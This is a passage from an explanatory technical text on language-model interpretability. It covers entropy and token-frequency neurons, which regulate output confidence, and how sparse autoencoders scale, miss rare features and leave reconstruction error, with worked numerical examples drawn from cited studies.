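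*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) identified neurons that respond to particular tokens, and over 80% of them suppress the token that activates them. Like negative heads under the third theory, the suppressing neurons counter repetition of the current token. Head 10.7 differs because it depends on the token the model is about to predict, and it can attend to a word much earlier in the text.

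## Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the last layer of a language model make it more or less sure of its whole prediction while hardly changing which word it prefers. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these *entropy neurons* act and also described *token-frequency neurons*, which move the prediction towards or away from overall word frequencies.

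### The cost of being too sure

Language models train on cross-entropy, the same loss as the addition network. This loss is close to zero when the model gives the actual next token a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Once the addition network ranks the right answer first, scaling up all its logits always lowers the loss, so only weight decay limits its confidence. In text, greater confidence can raise the loss. Suppose one word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 ranks them in the same order, but its average loss is 1.39, because its loss is 4.6 each time the second word appears.

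Stolfo and colleagues measure confidence mainly by the entropy of the model's output, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. They acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence.

A model can change its entropy without changing its ranking by scaling all its logits together. Take three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, and then halve them:

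| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Loss if the first token is right | Loss if the second token is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 1.41 |

Halving raises the loss by roughly 0.3 when the first token is right and lowers it by roughly 0.7 when the second is. If one of these two tokens always comes next, halving lowers the average loss when the first choice is wrong more than about 26% of the time.

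### Directions that barely reach the logits

In 2023 Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed unusual neurons in GPT-2 and guessed that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* independently identified them and named them entropy neurons, because increasing their activations changed the output's entropy more than increasing those of other neurons. These neurons have large output weights, so they add long vectors to the stream, but they barely change the tokens' relative scores. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training would probably have shrunk these if they were useless.

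To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each last-layer neuron's output weights and every token's unembedding weights, then took the variance across the vocabulary. A neuron with low variance changes all logits by about the same amount, and softmax cancels a uniform change. In GPT-2 small, they selected six neurons with low variance and large weights.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ of GPT-2 small turns the 768 numbers in the residual stream into 50,257 logits. Singular value decomposition writes it as

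$$W_U = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Moving the stream one unit along direction $i$ changes the logits by a vector of length $\sigma_i$. Sorted from largest to smallest, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an effective null space, where even a long vector hardly changes any logit. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

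It is strange that such a space exists, since the matrix has to fit 50,257 tokens into 768 dimensions and could have used the dozen or so that the space takes up. Dropout may be part of the reason. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The matrix had lower singular values in the dropout version, especially among the ten or so smallest. But Pythia models trained without dropout also have entropy neurons, so dropout can't be necessary. The directions may also have other uses. Nicola Cancedda has linked them to attention sinks, where many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text.

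The neurons affect the output through the final normalization. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and the logits are 4, 2 and 0. A neuron adds a vector of length 5 in a null-space direction perpendicular to the stream, which increases the stream's length to $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} = 11.2$. The normalization divides by a number proportional to the length, so every logit is multiplied by 10/11.2 = 0.89, and the top token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.84. Halving the logits, as in the table, would take a vector of length 17.3.

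The effect is larger if the stream already has a component in that direction. If that component is 6 and the orthogonal component is 8, adding 5 gives a length of $\sqrt{8^2 + 11^2} = 13.6$ and multiplies the logits by 0.74. Subtracting 5 gives a length of 8.1 and multiplies them by 1.24, so the same mechanism can make a model more confident.

The ranking can still change in a real model. After the division, GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned constant that the neurons can't rescale, so two nearly tied tokens can swap places. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, has no such constant.

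### Freezing the normalization

If this account is right, an entropy neuron should lose most of its effect when the divisor can't change. Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron and took the mean absolute change in loss as its total effect (TE). Repeating this with the divisor held at its original value gave the direct effect (DE). The share of the neuron's effect that goes through the normalization is

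$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}.$$

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons did not differ significantly. The two effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The test is easy to interpret because only the normalization and the unembedding come after a last-layer neuron. However, an average of absolute changes measures the size of a neuron's effect but not whether the neuron helps.

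The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In each model, the neurons that wrote most heavily into the null space tended to have the largest share of their effect through the normalization. For the so-called entropy neurons, that share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The researchers suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap, but they didn't test this.

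Researchers who calculate direct effects with the divisor held fixed, a shortcut called direct logit attribution, will miss these neurons. By this measure an entropy neuron adds almost nothing to any logit, so it looks inert. The formula for repair by normalization, from "Self-repair on ordinary text", shows what the shortcut leaves out. Setting the neuron's own direct effect to zero gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit}$$

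where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. The change is proportional to a logit that the *other* components built up. Adding up separate contributions can't capture this, because the neuron multiplies the total.

Stolfo and colleagues tested what the scaling does on real text using neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 small (neuron 2378 in layer 11). They capped its activity at its average value and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. The cap slightly lowered the loss where the model had been right and considerably raised it where the model had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduces the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B likewise raises the loss on correct predictions and lowers it on confidently wrong ones.

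### Neurons that follow word frequencies

When the context gives no information about the next token, a model predicts best by matching the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from these frequencies. They used Pythia-410M because they could count the tokens in its public training text.

Let $f_i$ be token $i$'s share of the training text. The distance between the frequencies and the model's output $p$ is the KL divergence

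$$D(f \,\|\, p) = \sum_i f_i \ln \frac{f_i}{p_i}.$$

Over 10,000 tokens, the model's prediction was closer to the token frequencies when the model was less sure, as measured by the entropy of its output.

The matching direction in logit space is

$$v_i = \ln f_i - \text{mean}(\ln f).$$

If we add $\alpha v$ to the logits, softmax multiplies each token's probability by $f_i^\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A positive $\alpha$ makes common tokens more likely relative to rare ones, and a negative $\alpha$ does the opposite.

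To find neurons that act through this direction, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each last-layer neuron and then shifted the logits back along $v$ until their component in that direction matched the original. Any remaining change in loss could not have come from the frequency direction. For several neurons, this correction removed a substantial part of the effect on loss. Ablating these neurons also changed the output distribution's distance from the token frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. The researchers call them token-frequency neurons.

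When one of them, 23.417, is more active, the model's output moves closer to the token frequencies and the model becomes less confident. Surprisingly, the neuron's output points against $v$, so it makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. The researchers conclude that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

For example, suppose three tokens have frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which are the squared frequencies, rescaled to sum to 1. Subtracting $v$ once makes the probabilities match the frequencies exactly, and entropy rises from 0.59 to 0.90. If the model already favoured rare tokens too much, the same subtraction would move it further from the frequencies.

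Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small also have token-frequency neurons, and about 60% of these neurons' effect ran through the frequency direction. The token frequencies for GPT-2 were estimated from a sample of OpenWebText. In GPT-2 small, the entropy neurons moved the output toward or away from the token frequencies much more than the token-frequency neurons did, so the token-frequency neurons probably matter less there. Both models also have neurons whose effect grows when the frequency direction is held fixed, so their push along that direction normally offsets part of their other effects.

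### Repeated text

Models become very confident when a passage repeats, because induction heads can copy what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues studied this by repeating 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token sequence, and running many such sequences through GPT-2 small. In the second half of each sequence, the loss and entropy both fell sharply, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activity substantially.

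They then capped each neuron in the second half at its average activity from the first half. Capping 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron had been making the model much less certain. Capping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy. These two may lengthen the residual stream less, or shorten it, as in the subtraction example above.

In these artificial sequences the copied token is always right, so lowering confidence can only hurt, but on real text it can help. For example, after "Mr. Smith", a later "Mr." might well introduce someone else. In 1,000 passages of web text in which a six-token phrase occurred twice, capping 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when it is least clear whether the text will go on repeating.

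To test whether the induction heads cause this, the researchers forced the three strongest, heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, to attend only to the first token, where such heads tend to attend when they have nothing to copy. Restricting head 5.1 alone cut the average activity of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Restricting either of the other two alone made little difference, but restricting all three brought the neuron close to its level on unrepeated text. Restricting comparable heads from the same layers had little effect.

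The neuron seems to depend mostly on whether the text is repeating. When the researchers replaced the output of head 5.1 with its average over the repeated half, which removes information about any particular token, the neuron's activity fell only from about 9 to 8. But supplying the same average in the first half did little, so a signal from the induction heads isn't enough on its own. For five of the six neurons, the signal arrives indirectly. Head 11.8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contribute strongly to the change in activity, while the induction heads' direct contribution often pushes it in the opposite direction. The researchers leave the intermediate steps for future work.

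Token-frequency neurons also respond to repetition, but some of them have the opposite effect. In Pythia-410M, capping neuron 23.417 and two others on repeated text raised the entropy, so these neurons were making the model more confident, whereas 23.417 makes it less confident on ordinary text. These results can be consistent, because suppressing common tokens can either spread out a prediction or sharpen it, depending on whether the favoured token is common.

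### GPT-2 without normalization

Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run with fixed divisors. These models provide a strong test because their entropy neurons cannot change the divisor.

One study identified three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model fine-tuned to work without normalization, ablating them changed neither the entropy nor the loss. The neurons still had large weights and wrote to the null space after fine-tuning, but the normalization they relied on to affect the entropy was gone.

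The models without normalization were also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a typo because the 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.

The loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this. Removing the three neurons from the original GPT-2 Medium cut the entropy by about 3%, but removing normalization cut it by about 12%. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned copy that kept its normalization. The copy's entropy then matched that of the model without normalization, but a loss gap of about 0.06 remained, and extra fine-tuning didn't close it. Removing normalization also changes the inputs to every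 attention head and MLP, which may make the model's confidence less accurate for reasons unrelated to the last layer.

Calibration worsened much less in GPT-2 XL, where the error rose from 0.022 to 0.025. Entropy fell only from 2.396 to 2.381, and the fine-tuned copy that kept its normalization was even more confident, with an entropy of 2.358. Part of the overconfidence in the smaller models might therefore come from fine-tuning, since the main comparison for GPT-2 Medium is with the original model. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL makes the model more confident, and they present this as the reverse of what happens in the smaller models. But they also report that ablation lowers entropy in GPT-2 Medium, which means it makes that model more confident too, so one of the two statements must be a mistake.

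Normalization seems to matter more on unusual inputs. On The Pile, the GPT-2 XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median losses were similar (1.09 and 1.01). The difference came from three of the 10,000 sequences, which contained characters such as tabs and form feeds that were missing from the fine-tuning text. The loss on some single tokens exceeded a million. A fixed divisor doesn't grow with the norm of the residual stream, so an abnormally large norm can produce enormous logits.

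Removing normalization also affected other parts of the network. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token of a text normally has a vector nearly ten times as long as those of later tokens. Without normalization, the lengths were similar, and the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Direct logit attribution also became exact, which follows mathematically from removing normalization.

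### Context against memory

The induction results suggest that entropy neurons suppress copying. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this with prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy" from the context, answer "France" from memory, or give some other answer. The researchers replaced the activity of the entropy neurons with its average and counted how often the type of answer changed, then did the same with 100 random sets of last-layer neurons for comparison.

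In Phi-1.5 they ablated 12 neurons, less than 0.2% of the last layer. The table gives the percentage of answers of each type that switched, with the average for random sets in brackets:

| Original answer | Switched to context | Switched to memory | Switched to something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| From context | – | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| From memory | 0.4 (0.2) | – | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Something else | 2.5 (0.3) | 1.1 (0.2) | – |

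Ablating the entropy neurons moved more answers towards the context than ablating random neurons did, and the same shift reached 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The effect is small and concentrated in answers that originally came from neither memory nor the context. Only 0.4% of the answers from memory switched to the context, so when the two conflict, the neurons rarely determine which one the model follows. The result was also weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where ablating about 8 or 9% of the random sets of neurons changed at least as many answers as ablating the entropy neurons.

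Scaling alone also can't cause these switches, because the researchers always took the model's most likely token, and scaling all logits by the same factor doesn't change which token that is. Llama-3-8B has no learned constant after its normalization, so any switch must come from the neurons' small direct effect on individual logits. Phi-1.5 uses LayerNorm, which adds such a constant, so there the constant could also change the top token when the leading logits are close. The experiment therefore measures a side effect of entropy neurons more than their main effect, which would appear in the probability the model gives to each answer.

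### Before and after post-training

Post-training, the further training that usually turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, changes how confident the model is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons cause this change. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they took the 25% of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the most uniform effect on the logits. The pretrained and post-trained versions shared most of these neurons, and the shared neurons had very similar weights. Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the differences in confidence.

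The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that post-training leaves the neurons' output weights mostly intact. Changes in earlier layers could still make these neurons more or less active, which would alter the model's confidence. The selection may also have missed some of the relevant neurons. Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons in Llama-3-8B that write most to the null space have smaller weights than others, so they stopped using weight size as a criterion. A search limited to the 25% of neurons with the largest weights would probably exclude many of them in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing how active the neurons are in the two versions, and ablating them in both, would be a more direct test.

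## Rare and weak features

The addition network represents every input with the same five frequencies. A language model has to represent people, places, chemical elements, coding errors and many other things, hardly any of which matter for a given word.

Two hypotheses explain how so much could fit into a vector of a few thousand numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions, which interfere only slightly as long as few features are active at once. If both are right, we should be able to find the features by searching for a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any one activation.

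### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries out this search. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and rebuilds it in two steps. The encoder computes an activity $f_i$ for each entry in a dictionary, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions $d_i$, each scaled by its activity:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

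Training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many entries at once.

Suppose $x$ is a vector of two numbers and three entries have directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same directions with no offsets, and $\lambda = 0.1$. If only the second feature is present, with strength 3, then $x = (-1.5, 2.6)$. The encoder's products are −1.5, 3 and −1.5, so only the second entry is active. The decoder returns exactly $x$, and the loss is only the penalty, 0.3. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions when only one is present at a time. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, then $x = (0.5, 0.87)$, the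 activities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction is half as long as $x$.

The penalty also pulls activities below their true values. In the first case, an activity of 2.95 has a slightly lower loss than the correct 3. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by using TopK, a design that drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activities for each token.

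An entry need not match a feature that the model itself uses, although researchers often call both "features".

### How often a concept has to occur

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The SAEs had between one million and 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. Many entries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

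To find out which concepts had their own entry, the researchers gave the model a prompt naming a concept and took the five most active entries on the last token. Claude described what each entry responds to, and a human judged whether the description singled out the concept. They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had an entry and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was slightly below one divided by the number of living entries:

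| Dictionary entries | Dead | Alive | Concept has an even chance if it occurs roughly once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of living entries in each of the three dictionaries, the curves nearly coincided. If this pattern holds, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living entries.

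The rule is approximate. The researchers counted frequency by searching for the concept's name, which also picks up other uses of a word such as "lead". They trained the SAEs on text much like the model's training data, so the experiment can't show whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in the model's data matters. A missing entry doesn't mean the model lacks the concept, since entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

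Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name many streets in them, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

### How reconstruction improves with size

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million entries. With changes to the training method, only 7% of those entries were dead by the same 10-million-token test. Most of the dead entries in Claude's largest dictionary were therefore probably training failures, not entries for concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

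They measured reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation. For $n$ entries with $k$ active, it followed

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, and $B(k)$ is a floor that no dictionary size removes. With 50 active entries, their fitted constants give $\alpha = 0.18$ and a floor of 0.19:

| Entries | Reducible error | Floor | Total |
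|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16 million | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the trained dictionaries. Doubling the dictionary removes only about 12% of the reducible error. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The section "What feature dictionaries leave unexplained" covers what makes up the irreducible error.

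Gao and colleagues fitted this law at one layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a version without the floor at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published SAEs. The exponent was lower in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, within roughly 0.03 of the GPT-4 value at the same depth. In the larger model, one measure of the curvature of the activations' shape explained 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. But most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, which is too few to tell a slow improvement from a high floor. Training budgets also differed with dictionary size.

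Larger dictionaries need more data as well. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4, where a dictionary ten times larger needed about 4.5 times as many tokens to finish training. They expect this slower growth to break down eventually, because each entry would otherwise receive almost no training signal. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models the joint effect of dictionary size and the diversity of the training activations, with sparsity held fixed, and estimates where reconstruction saturates for each size and training budget.

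### Rarely active, or active with little effect

A feature can be weak because it is rarely active or because it changes the output little when active. Firing rates and the coverage of cities and elements relate to rarity. Measuring a feature's influence on the output requires an intervention, such as zero-ablating a single entry.

Templeton and colleagues measured how much each entry raised the logit of "sad" relative to "happy" after the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. Of the two entries with the largest effect, one responds to someone wanting to be alone and the other to expressions of sadness. Ranking entries by how strongly they were active was less informative about their influence, and put an entry that fires on "be" in phrases like "want to be" near the top.

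An entry's average effect over text depends on both how often it is active and how much it matters when it is. Suppose one entry is active on 1 token in 100 and reduces the loss by 0.01 there, while another is active on 1 token in 10 million and reduces it by 5. The first has 200 times the average effect, although the second matters far more when its concept appears. Reconstruction error is also biased towards common features, and it ignores influence because it measures only the size of the missing vector.

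To see how much the missing part matters, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from the 16-million-entry SAE. The loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on the common scale where deleting the activations scores zero. Deletion does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale.

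They also ablated single entries in GPT-2 small and found that the effect was concentrated on the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the output tokens, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. This measures how focused an entry's effect is, and a focused effect can be tiny. A small effect also doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, since self-repair may hide the loss of an entry.

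### Correlated features in narrow dictionaries

A feature too rare to get its own entry in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can still distort the other entries. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single entry. When the features occurred independently, the entry matched the more common one. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the entry became a mixture of the two. When the two occurred together less often than chance, the entry included a negative amount of the second.

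Reconstruction error causes this. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%, and ignore the sparsity penalty and offsets. An entry pointing exactly along the first feature misses the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the entry 17 degrees towards the second feature adds a small error on the 30% but reduces the error on the 10%, so the average falls to 0.07. The best entry for reconstruction therefore matches neither feature.

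To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to a trained SAE, then trained both it and an unchanged copy on another 250 million tokens. If the old entries had contained parts of features that now had their own entries, the old entries should shift along the new entries' directions. The hedging score is the size of this shift minus the size of the shift along random directions. Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 entries, hedging was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer entries, but the score did not reach zero at any size.

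Widening the dictionary worsens a different problem, called absorption. An entry for "cities in the USA" may stop firing on Detroit once Detroit has its own entry, leaving arbitrary gaps in what the general entry covers. The sparsity penalty causes absorption because it is lower for one active entry than for two.

Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is a major reason why SAEs do worse than simple classifiers at detecting concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of standard ones slightly lowered the average score, and didn't help when labelled examples were scarce or one class was rare. Dictionary size made little difference. If hedging were the main problem, larger dictionaries should have done better,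 but the smallest SAEs tested had about 16,000 entries, already beyond the range where hedging falls fastest.

### Dictionaries for one subject

An SAE can learn rare concepts with less compute if it is trained on text where they are common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general SAE for Gemma-2b with 16,384 entries. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar web text, then fine-tuned the SAE on the retrieved text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting SAE on general web text.

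They then counted how many tokens in physics papers were among the ten tokens most promoted by at least one dictionary entry. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. It also hurt the model's performance less when its reconstruction replaced the real activations on physics text. This is good evidence that the general dictionary missed concepts the model represents. It's weaker evidence that those concepts now have their own entries, because an entry can promote a rare word without responding to the matching concept.

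Rare concepts also lose out within a specialised dataset, so Muhamed and colleagues tried replacing the average loss over $N$ examples with a tilted one,

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{tL_j}\right).$$

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the tilted loss with $t = 2$ is 2.66. Larger values of $t$ move it closer to the worst example's loss. Using the tilted loss gave broader coverage of rare concepts but less precise control over individual ones.

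A practical test used SAEs for Pythia-70M that were fine-tuned, without the tilted loss, on text retrieved using five short biographies. Their features were used to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 12.5% higher than with general SAEs.

### Does the tail belong to the model or the method?

The London boroughs example shows that a language model knows many rare things, regardless of what an SAE finds, but it doesn't show that each has its own direction. Some of the SAE's millions of dictionary entries might instead be pieces of a smaller number of features that don't fit the SAE's assumptions.

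The addition network represents numbers on a circle, which takes up two dimensions, and no single direction stands for a number. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. As the number of entries rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, one per entry, and the loss kept falling slightly. If this happens in language models, common curved features could use up entries that would otherwise go to rare concepts.

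One model divides an SAE's $N$ entries among features. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ entries, and the total loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$. If each feature needs exactly one entry, the best choice is to cover the $N$ most common features, as the results for Claude suggest. Suppose instead that frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that extra entries keep reducing a curved feature's loss as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

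It isn't clear that real SAEs behave this way. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, an SAE could use 10,000 or more entries to represent a hollow sphere. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as real features vary in strength, it used only about two per dimension. Neighbouring arcs should also produce entries with nearly identical directions, but few entries in the Gemma SAEs they examined had such a neighbour, and in the cases they checked, the neighbour was dead.

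Their estimate of $\alpha$ is also doubtful. In two Gemma SAEs, firing rates fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. They leave the question open.

Curvature seems to affect how well SAEs reconstruct activations. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes, varying dimension and curvature independently. Dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. This supports the view that the method causes some of the difficulty, but the evidence concerns reconstruction error, not the number of dictionary entries.

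*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard SAEs also distort the relations between general and specific concepts in artificial data. It proposes an encoder that picks one dictionary entry at a time, subtracts its contribution and looks for the next entry in what remains. This encoder recovered the hierarchy better, but the tests on real networks used vision and vision-language models.

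Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can help distinguish rare features from slices of a more common one. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one entry stood for San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two such entries, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. These could be real, rarer concepts or slices of one feature. A group of earthquake entries, however, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, so they look more like the first entries for a rare concept.

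*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations combine a fixed set of basic features. It proves that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries approximately recover more of these features, starting with the most common. The theory therefore predicts that entries in a small dictionary will persist in every larger one, and that a sufficiently large dictionary will contain both general and specific features. For example, a general San Francisco entry should remain alongside the specific ones. If it disappeared each time the dictionary grew, the eleven entries would look more like a product of the dictionary's size.

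## What feature dictionaries leave unexplained

An SAE's reconstruction error is the original activation minus its reconstruction, $x - \hat{x}$. Larger dictionaries reduce this error, but the curve fitted for GPT-4 levels off above zero. Measuring the error's size leaves open what it consists of and how much the model depends on it.

### Two scores for one error

The first score is the variance explained,

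$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. For the second score, researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure how much the loss on the next token rises.

An SAE can explain almost all of an activation's variance and still raise the model's loss sharply when its reconstruction replaces the activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10 and has no effect on the next word. The second is 1 or −1 and determines which of two words the model favors, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.95. An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and always returns 0 for the second misses 1 unit of variance out of 101, so it explains 99%. But the model now gives each word a probability of 0.5, and its loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69. This can happen because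 variance explained weights each direction by how much it varies, while later layers may depend most on directions that vary little.

In the addition network the disagreement went the other way, since deleting the unexplained part of the logits lowered the loss.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector itself. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from The Pile, fitting each prediction on 150,000 and scoring it on the rest.

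A single vector $a$ can predict much of the squared length of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error, with $a \cdot x \approx \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, where $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. This prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared length, depending on the SAE, layer and model. In one set of Gemma 2 9B SAEs, simpler predictors such as the activation's length or the model's loss did much worse. Token identity predicted better than the activation only in the first few layers.

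"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" also fits a matrix $b$ so that $b\,x$, where $x$ is the model's activation vector, approximates the whole error vector. This explains between 15% and 72% of the variance, and less for wider dictionaries and those with more active entries. The abstract's summary, that about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length can be predicted linearly, therefore fits some of these sparse autoencoders but not all.

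Researchers have found that multiplying a small sparse autoencoder's squared error at each token by one constant gives a good estimate of a larger one's squared error at the same token. Adding dictionary entries therefore mostly leaves the same tokens badly reconstructed.

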